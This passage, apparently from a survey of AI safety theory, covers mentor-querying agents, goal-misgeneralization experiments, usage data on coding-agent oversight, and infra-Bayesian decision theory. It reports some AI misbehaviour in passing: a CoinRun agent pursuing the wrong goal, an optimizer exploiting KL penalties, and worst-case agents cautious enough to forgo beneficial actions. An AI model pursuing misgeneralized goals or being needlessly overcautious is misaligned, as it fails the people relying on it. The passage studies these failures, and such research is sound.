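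Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They can't give a rate for either result. The agent may also improve on the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true world model and $E$ some event, and consider a second model $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, both models predict the agent's experience equally well, so no evidence can count against $\mu_E$ without also counting against the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the selected models. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case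 value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks. The probability that it ever causes $E$ for the first time without the mentor is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the truth's initial share of belief and $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$.

Designers only need to trust the mentor not to cause $E$ and to include models complex enough to detect it; they don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. A similar construction gives an optimizer room to misbehave in the theorem about KL penalties and Bayesian imitators, but here it makes the agent cautious.

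This caution has serious drawbacks. Suppose that, after watching the mentor for a while, the agent gives the true model of the world 10% probability, and that describing $E$ takes ten extra bits, so that $c_E$ is about 1/1,000. Keeping the risk below 1% then requires a $\beta$ of about 0.999999, and the agent must plan for worlds it considers extremely unlikely. The theorem also treats good and bad surprises alike. An agent this pessimistic would probably leave the first cure for a disease to the mentor, because that is an unprecedented event too. Finally, Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent can run only with very simple sets of models.

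### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to an agent that has no reward and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. For each action $a$, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model $\pi'$ gives, and it asks with whatever probability is left over:

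$$\pi(a) = \min_{\pi'} \pi'(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi(a).$$

Suppose a self-driving car has two plausible models of its human driver. Under one model, the driver brakes 70% of the time and continues 30% of the time. Under the other, the driver brakes 90% of the time and continues 10%. The car then brakes 70% of the time, continues 10% and asks the driver in the remaining 20%. If one of the two models is correct, the car never chooses an action on its own more often than the driver would.

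A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight $w$, it stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. With $w$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 0.01%, that is 99%. The expected amount of asking, over an unlimited lifetime, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

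where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so the agent must ask less and less often. But for two actions and the same $w$ and $\alpha$, the limit is about $5\times10^{15}$, which would allow it to ask at every step for trillions of steps.

Another theorem shows that an event which is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. Over 1,000 steps with the same settings, the bound is informative only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about $e^{-17{,}000{,}000}$, so in practice it covers only things that the demonstrator would never do.

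Actual performance can be much better than these bounds. In a small simulation, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, with fixed probabilities for each client. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, each with about 12,000 requests, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of requests. No clients left, though they would have done so once they had strong evidence that someone was choosing their restaurants wrongly. The simulation favoured the method because the 531,441 models included the true one and all had the same simple form.

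Cohen and colleagues recommend this imitator as a base policy for KL penalties, though they say it is intractable and that they lack the tools to test the proposal.

### Similar situations instead of Bayesian beliefs

Plaut and colleagues avoid these calculations by assuming that advice carries over between similar situations. In round $t$ the agent observes a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for that situation under a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the regret is

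$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

The assumption about similarity, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that for some constant $L$ and all situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

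For example, if a driving instructor slows down for a bend on a wet road, slowing down is also nearly the best choice when the road is slightly wetter.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the mentor may be certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections and chooses the right action in each section independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. A wrong action does little harm within one section, but the errors add up.

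Suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. The average risk of catastrophe per wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

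The mentor in this construction can follow any pattern of actions across the sections, so the class of possible mentor policies has infinite VC dimension. The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a more restricted class containing the mentor's policy. It also assumes that this class has either finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension with sufficiently spread-out situations, which are the two conditions for sublinear regret in ordinary online learning. A mentor who brakes above some unknown speed follows a threshold rule, which only the second condition covers.

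The algorithm uses a standard online learner to predict the mentor's action, and the learner improves by asking the mentor at random times. The agent follows the prediction only if the mentor has already chosen that action in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks. Even if the prediction is wrong, local generalization limits the harm to $L$ times the distance to the earlier situation.

The total risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times the largest harm from any one mistake. Over a million rounds with one-dimensional situations and $L = 1$, the theorem allows about 100,000 questions and roughly 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.01%, so the total risk is at most 1%. Constant and logarithmic factors would increase these figures. As $T$ grows, the total risk falls roughly as $T^{-1/3}$ and the share of rounds with a question falls roughly as $T^{-1/6}$.

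Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when no mistake is fatal, it can also learn that class when mistakes can be fatal, provided it can ask a mentor for help. This conclusion depends on local generalization. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, and they prove that no agent can guarantee safety with few questions, even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

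### Worlds that the agent can change for good

In that model, the agent's performance depends on the situations it faces, and the mentor gets no credit for steering towards better ones. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to decision processes in which actions have lasting effects. It compares an agent and a mentor who start in the same state and then act separately for $T$ steps. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, its regret includes the reward lost at every later step.

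The algorithm is almost the same, and the proof relies on the assumption that taking the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. Any drift from the states the mentor's action would have led to counts as a form of damage. The guarantee against catastrophe keeps the total expected damage small, so the agent's whole path stays close to one the mentor might have taken. A unit of damage can reduce reward by at most about $T$ units, one for each remaining step. Regret is therefore at most about $T$ times a quantity that approaches zero, which makes it sublinear.

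If a state consists of $n$ numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows the resulting share of steps on which the agent asks, ignoring constants.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Share of steps with a question over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
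| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

This happens because the agent must ask about examples throughout the state space, and the number needed to cover that space grows exponentially with its dimension. The 2025 paper calls its algorithm "not ready for practical usage", partly for this reason. Starting with a set of recorded decisions would reduce how much the agent has to ask.

Kosoy's method avoids this growth because it assumes a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one. Kosoy's agent can also outperform a safe but mediocre adviser, while the 2025 result guarantees only that the agent's performance approaches the mentor's.

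### Can neural networks recognize when to ask?

The 2025 algorithm requires exact distances between situations, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Choosing how to measure distance is difficult. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look almost the same, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a safe measure would have to place them far apart.

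Plaut also helped test the idea on a neural network. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. A second agent, trained with the coin in varied places, served as the expert and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help.

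Asking helped in every version of the experiment, each of which used 1,000 random seeds, but the timing of the questions was poor. Agents that asked when their action probabilities were uncertain usually did so at the right-hand wall, after they had missed the coin. They rarely asked when they first met a coin in the wrong place. Methods that looked for unusual images or unusual internal features did better, but the best of these only matched asking at random, which clearly beat the methods based on action probabilities.

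Trinh and colleagues trained help-requesting policies directly on the test levels, which developers could not normally do, to see how much better an agent could perform. These policies far outperformed every other method. The one that saw the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, which saw only the first agent's internal features, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and tended to ask near ledges.

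The likely explanation is that the first agent's features do not represent the coin, since going right was enough to earn the reward in training. Two situations that call for different actions can then look identical to the agent. The theorems require only that a suitable measure of similarity exists and that the agent can compute distances in it, but the network's own features did not provide such a measure in this experiment.

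In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, in which agents could also take control back from the expert. It covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments.

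The researchers then looked for what was limiting the methods' performance. Telling the methods exactly which of their candidate policies would do best at test time barely helped in most environments. Replacing the candidates with policies trained on the test environments, with access to the expert, greatly improved performance in 10 of the environments. They concluded that rules such as "ask when confidence falls below a threshold" are too simple.

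Both studies test only part of the theory, because the agents did not learn from the expert's answers. They also measured average reward, which can make random asking look safer than it is. Help at any point in a level may let an agent recover from earlier mistakes. But if a task contains one fatal decision, an agent that asks on a random 10% of steps will make that decision without help 90% of the time.

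### How far to trust the mentor

The bounds by Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that meets them can still be unsafe if its mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of a fatal error in each decision has about a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without one. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding high-stakes applications for which nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe.

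In all these models, the mentor chooses the action when the agent asks for help. The human supervisor of a coding agent usually approves or rejects an action that the agent has proposed, and the theorems do not cover this kind of supervision. Judging a proposed action may be harder than choosing one. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into such a complex sequence alone. For example, an engineer who would never write a script that deletes a company's backups might still approve one after a quick look.

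### When deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often such questions arise in real use. The company studied Claude Code, its programming agent, and a sample of about a million actions that its Claude models took through other companies' software. Claude itself classified the data.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The most common reasons for stopping were:

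- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before taking an action (11%)

Most of these questions are about what the user wants or what the agent lacks. Only requests for approval closely resemble the problem the theorists study, which is whether an action is safe. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its explanation doesn't mention delegation, pessimism or distances between situations, so it gives no reason to think these theorems led to the behaviour.

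Other safeguards do not depend on the agent's judgment. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every action. New users switch to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Watching works for errors a person can undo, but an interruption comes too late when an action is both instantaneous and irreversible.

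Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the sampled actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. If an agent could reliably recognize irreversible actions, it could ask before each one and still act alone more than 99% of the time. This would require far fewer requests than asking about everything unfamiliar, as the theorists' agents do. But a million actions would still include about 8,000 irreversible ones, and an error rate of one in a thousand would make eight of those mistakes, though most would probably be minor. An agent may also fail to notice that an action is irreversible, for example if the folder it deletes has no backup.

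### When the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees assume realizability. Kosoy's list must include the true world and adviser, Cohen and Hutter's must include the true world and mentor, and Plaut and colleagues' agent must know a class that contains the mentor's policy.

If the realizability assumption is false, an agent can stop asking for help too soon. Suppose every hypothesis Kosoy's agent considers gives the adviser some chance of opening a certain valve, but the real adviser never opens it because doing so would destroy the plant. The agent will consider the valve safe and may open it without delegating. Making the agent more cautious about which hypothesis is true does not help, because all of them imply that the valve is safe. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda regard realizability as infeasible in many real settings, since a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly.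 They leave the case where the assumption is only approximately true to later research.

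## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true

The guarantees for agents that ask for help depend on the realizability assumption. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to weaken that assumption. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives an exact probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave the rest open, so an agent can benefit from that regularity without a correct model of everything else.

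### Why the true world is missing

A classical theorem guarantees that a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually match what happens, provided the learner gives the truth any initial probability above zero. If none of its hypotheses is true, its predictions may never improve.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the learner's forecast settles at 50%, the best its hypotheses allow. But if the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just been coming up, and the next run is all the other side. More data doesn't help, because each run is twice as long as the one before.

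An AI system in the real world is in a similar position, because it can calculate only with hypotheses simpler than itself, while the world contains the system, its computer and other agents that may be just as complex. If another agent can predict the system perfectly, the system can't have a perfect model of that agent, because that model would have to include a perfect model of the system itself. Gelb argues that this matters for alignment because AI systems may modify themselves, create successors, and deal with others who try to predict them. Kosoy said in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

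One of Gelb's readers objected that a learner does not always need to run its hypotheses. For example, a black box might report either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both quantities are very hard to calculate for large networks, but one test on a fully connected network shows which one the box reports. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that people could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent can learn from and that includes an exact description of the universe.

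### Choosing by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism starts from credal sets, which statisticians and economists had long used. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, none of which the agent prefers to the others. For example, one credal set over infinite sequences of bits contains every distribution under which all the even-numbered bits are zero. It doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits, so they can follow a pattern too complex for any computer to predict.

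Given a credal set $\mathcal K$, the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected reward:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal K}\ \mathbb{E}_p[r(a)].$$

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent can either take a sure 0.4 or make a bet that pays 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet's worst-case expected value is 0.3, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. A Bayesian has to settle on a single probability, and would take the bet if that probability were 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent would also take the bet if it learned that the probability lay between 0.45 and 0.55.

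Randomizing can also help this agent, although it never helps a Bayesian. Suppose the agent can bet for or against the event. Each bet has a worst-case value of 0.3, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss wins with probability 0.5 whatever the event's true probability, as long as the event does not depend on the toss. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to the sure 0.4.

People often show a similar dislike of unknown probabilities. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites the Ellsberg paradox, in which people can win $100 by betting correctly on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a bet on the second urn less, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, but an interval from 40% to 60% does if people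 value bets by their worst case, because a bet on either colour is then worth $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

An infra-Bayesian agent normally has many credal sets as hypotheses and gives each an ordinary prior probability. It values a policy by taking the worst case within each set and averaging these values across sets. If the true world belongs to one of the sets, the agent can learn this and do at least as well as that set guarantees. Such learning guarantees usually still assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, so they do not remove the need for the mentor in delegative reinforcement learning.

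### Updating without abandoning the plan

Credal sets alone cause trouble when an agent receives new information. If the agent updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, which is the obvious method, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Kosoy and Appel (who writes as Diffractor) give an example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post that launched the theory.

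An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is playing one of two games and has no probabilities for which. The first game pays 1 for naming the side that landed. The second pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, the second game pays 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", because that wins 1 in the first game and doesn't change the payoff in the second. The table shows the agent's expected payoffs before the toss for each answer it could give when the coin lands heads.

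| Answer if the coin lands heads | First game | Second game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the agent doesn't randomize, its best plan is to say "tails" every time. But if the coin lands heads, each answer scores 1 in one game and 0 in the other, so an agent that considers only its present situation has no reason to prefer either answer and may drop its plan.

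To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel make the agent remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. After multiplying by the one-half probability of tails, this is 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second. The agent adds these amounts to what each answer can still earn, also multiplied by one half. The totals match the figures in the table, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

Each possible world now needs a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale factor $\lambda$ for the probability of reaching the present situation, and a constant $b$ for the value of the branches that did not happen. An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of such triples, and the worst-case expected value of a reward function $f$ is

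$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\in\Psi}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

After each observation, the agent rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 still has a value of 0 and a constant reward of 1 still has a value of 1. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the right update depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, but Kosoy and Appel combined it with reinforcement learning.

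### Worlds that predict the agent

Gelb shows how a predictor, Omega, can exploit an ordinary Bayesian, Bob. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It asks Bob one of them, and he can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that his answer does not affect the truth, so the bet looks favourable. But Omega can predict his answers, and it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, so he loses about 48 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that allows Omega to choose the question in any way. Every bet then has a negative worst-case value, so she declines to play.

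In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Yet agents who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million, while agents who take both leave with $1,000.

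Standard reinforcement learning hypotheses describe how the world responds to an agent's actions, but cannot describe a predictor that responds to its policy. For Newcomb's problem, Kosoy and Appel let the agent treat the prediction as completely uncertain, but add an imaginary rule that it receives infinite reward if its choice ever contradicts the prediction. The agent never observes anything that conflicts with this rule, because a reliable predictor is never wrong. If the agent takes one box, it gets either $1 million or an infinite reward, so the worst case is $1 million. The worst case for taking both boxes is $1,000, so the agent takes one.

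Kosoy and Appel called this the Nirvana trick, and it looked like a hack at first. They later found that an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event, has the same effect, because a minimum over no possibilities counts as infinite.

The approach also covers counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns $499,950 on average, but an agent using causal decision theory refuses once the coin has landed heads. So does one using evidential decision theory, which bases choices on what they indicate about the world. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its update rule retains the value of the tails outcome.

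Kosoy told AXRP that the theory solves a very large class of such problems, with one important exception. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, nothing tests its prediction, so the imaginary rule doesn't help. The straightforward theory works only if outcomes do not depend on what the agent would do in situations with zero probability, a condition Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. The condition is met if the box is sometimes full by chance. Adding randomness to the agent's actions has a similar effect, but Kosoy considered this remedy "a little hacky".

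### Imprecise bandits

These puzzles show which decisions follow from the theory, but not how quickly an agent could learn to make them. Kosoy studied this in a bandit problem where each option has an unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. Each time the agent picks an option, an adversary chooses a distribution from that option's set, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret is the gap between its reward and the best reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets.

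For example, suppose a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes with the weather, the films and the lights. An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that each timing always produces the same distribution of traffic, which is false here. Adversarial linear bandit algorithms assume that each day's result depends linearly on the timing, but drivers may abruptly change their habits when a light becomes slightly slower. An imprecise bandit algorithm can learn the average number of trips while allowing for any split.

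Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, works in cycles:

1. From the hypotheses that still fit the data, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward.
2. It repeats that hypothesis's best option until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the remaining possibilities.
3. It discards the hypotheses that are too far from this average and starts again.

The algorithm is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what can happen under each one. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns roughly the guaranteed reward or more, even if the hypothesis is false. Outcomes that don't fit give the agent evidence against the hypothesis.

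Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over $N$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt{N}.$$

Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. $S$ measures the angle at which the credal sets meet the boundary of the possible outcomes, and $R$ measures how unevenly the conditions respond to changes in the hypothesis. If hypotheses with different best options are clearly distinguishable, regret grows only as $\log N$.

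Kosoy also proved that any bound of the $\sqrt{N}$ form must grow at least in proportion to $D_Z$, roughly as the square root of $1/S$, and as the cube root of $R$. These lower bounds leave considerable room for improvement, but they show that the dependence on the unfamiliar quantities $R$ and $S$ is not just an artifact of the proof.

The theorem requires each credal set to be defined by linear equations, such as one that fixes the average number of trips. This excludes the bet with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, because that range is defined by inequalities. When the only possible outcomes are winning and losing, the theorem allows only a single probability or complete ignorance. Inequalities can make learning much harder. In one family of examples that Kosoy constructed, where the options are points on a sphere in $D$ dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$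 when the sets are close to half-spaces. For $D = 21$ this is $N^{0.9}$, so the average regret per round falls very slowly.

### A prediction market for partial hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) removes the restriction to linear equations and allows any convex sets. It measures a problem's difficulty by how much reward an agent may have to give up while the remaining hypotheses are too similar for it to tell apart. If this loss shrinks fast enough as the hypotheses become more similar, and the agent can estimate the outcomes well, its regret grows no faster than time raised to some power below one. No algorithm can achieve this if the loss shrinks too slowly.

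The agent estimates outcomes with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against the market's probabilities when they conflict with its credal set. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true hypothesis would profit steadily from inaccurate probabilities, but no bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the total inaccuracy is limited. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total inaccuracy has a 99% chance of staying below about 12 over the whole run, where each round adds at most 1. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates reward, which keeps the agent from expecting too much reward.

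The new method reduces the dimension factor in the earlier bandit bound from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, the same as in ordinary linear bandits. It also covers decision processes with several steps per episode. Over $T$ episodes, the best earlier regret bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, while the new one grows as $\sqrt{T}$. For a million episodes, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring factors for the number of states, actions and steps. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve such a bound.

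The hope is that the theory will eventually apply to household robots, self-driving cars and automated investors. A household robot can predict fairly well how a cup will move when pushed, but it can only narrow down what the people in the kitchen might do. Their behaviour may also depend on what the robot did earlier.

### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) presented what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. Their agent handles problems with a few possible outcomes and no lasting state. It compares a fixed list of policies and stores only the corner points of each infradistribution, which are enough to find the worst case. Given a single ordinary prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

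In the first test of worst-case choice, one option paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change arbitrarily in every round, so past results didn't help predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It had a better worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Those agents are a weak baseline, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second option.

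Their version of Newcomb's problem had $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the second box. The agent correctly took only the second box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, and both boxes when it was less accurate. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that calculated each policy's average payoff from this information would have made the same choices.

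The most informative experiment was a bandit with a trap. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. A safe world had no penalties, but in a risky world the option with the more frequent reward occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 99% or 1%. The table shows the agents that always chose the option with the highest estimated value.

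| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian that badly underestimated the danger, and no better than one with accurate beliefs. Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and acts on it, did not fix the misinformed Bayesian's poor performance. When almost all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to regret in that setting, so the agent's median regret was equivalent to 99 such choices.

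A Bayesian could have avoided the trap even with inaccurate beliefs. The reported regrets imply that the higher-reward option gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian that knew which option this was and ignored the value of learning more would avoid it whenever it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with a Bayesian whose prior for the risky world is 1%.

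Neither this implementation nor the two theoretical papers trains a neural network. Aryal and colleagues list function approximation (which includes neural networks), continuous states and large sets of hypotheses among the open problems. The agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Is the caution excessive?

A reader of the 2020 introduction worried that worst-case reasoning would make an agent think of little but disasters, such as a meteor crashing through the ceiling while it plays slot machines. The reply was that a hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on its choices. The reader answered that a few things, such as tearful goodbyes, might still be worth doing before the meteor hits.

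The answer then depends on how the agent represents the meteor. Suppose saying goodbye loses the agent 1 unit of winnings if there is no meteor and is worth 10 units if there is. An agent that gives the meteor a 5% probability expects to gain 0.5 units and lose 0.95 by saying goodbye, so it keeps playing. An agent that treats the meteor's probability as unknown considers only the worst case, so it says goodbye. Designers can therefore avoid excessive caution by using ordinary probabilities for most dangers, but they have to decide which ones.

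Choosing the credal sets raises the same difficulty. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who knows only a range of probabilities must add a prior that the evidence doesn't justify, but someone also has to choose the range. If a bet's true probability of paying is 0.2, an agent that assumes a range from 0.3 to 0.7 has no valid guarantee.

Kosoy and Appel let the agent consider many sets at once, only one of which has to contain the truth. If several contain it, an agent with low regret does about as well as the best guarantee among them. Designers can even include the set of all possible distributions, which certainly contains the truth but guarantees almost nothing. The framework therefore still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which some useful partial description must be true.

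### What is new in the theory

Much of this overlaps with existing research. Robust reinforcement learning also plans for the worst case over a set of possible worlds. Appel and Kosoy say that most of that work assumes the agent trains in a reasonably accurate simulator and that the real world lies within a known distance of it, whereas their agent has to learn the sets from the real world. Adversarial learning allows the world to change arbitrarily between rounds, but it usually compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. For some multi-step problems, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with episode length. Comparing the agent with the best guaranteed reward avoids this problem, but it is a less demanding standard.

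The older methods are sometimes better. Kosoy notes that in a repeated game with finitely many moves, a standard adversarial algorithm has a regret bound that does not depend on how many moves the opponent can choose from. Other researchers use credal sets without the rest of infra-Bayesianism. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), for instance, infers them from several training sets to derive error bounds for a model that will be used on shifting data.

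The difficulty of the original posts has probably limited the theory's audience. One admirer called the sequence a favourite among 2020 agent foundations work, adding "I say this without actually understanding it". Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend the sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they did not write it for teaching. They direct newcomers to Gelb's five-part *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which begins with plain credal sets and introduces the more general objects in the last part.

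### The planned route to practice

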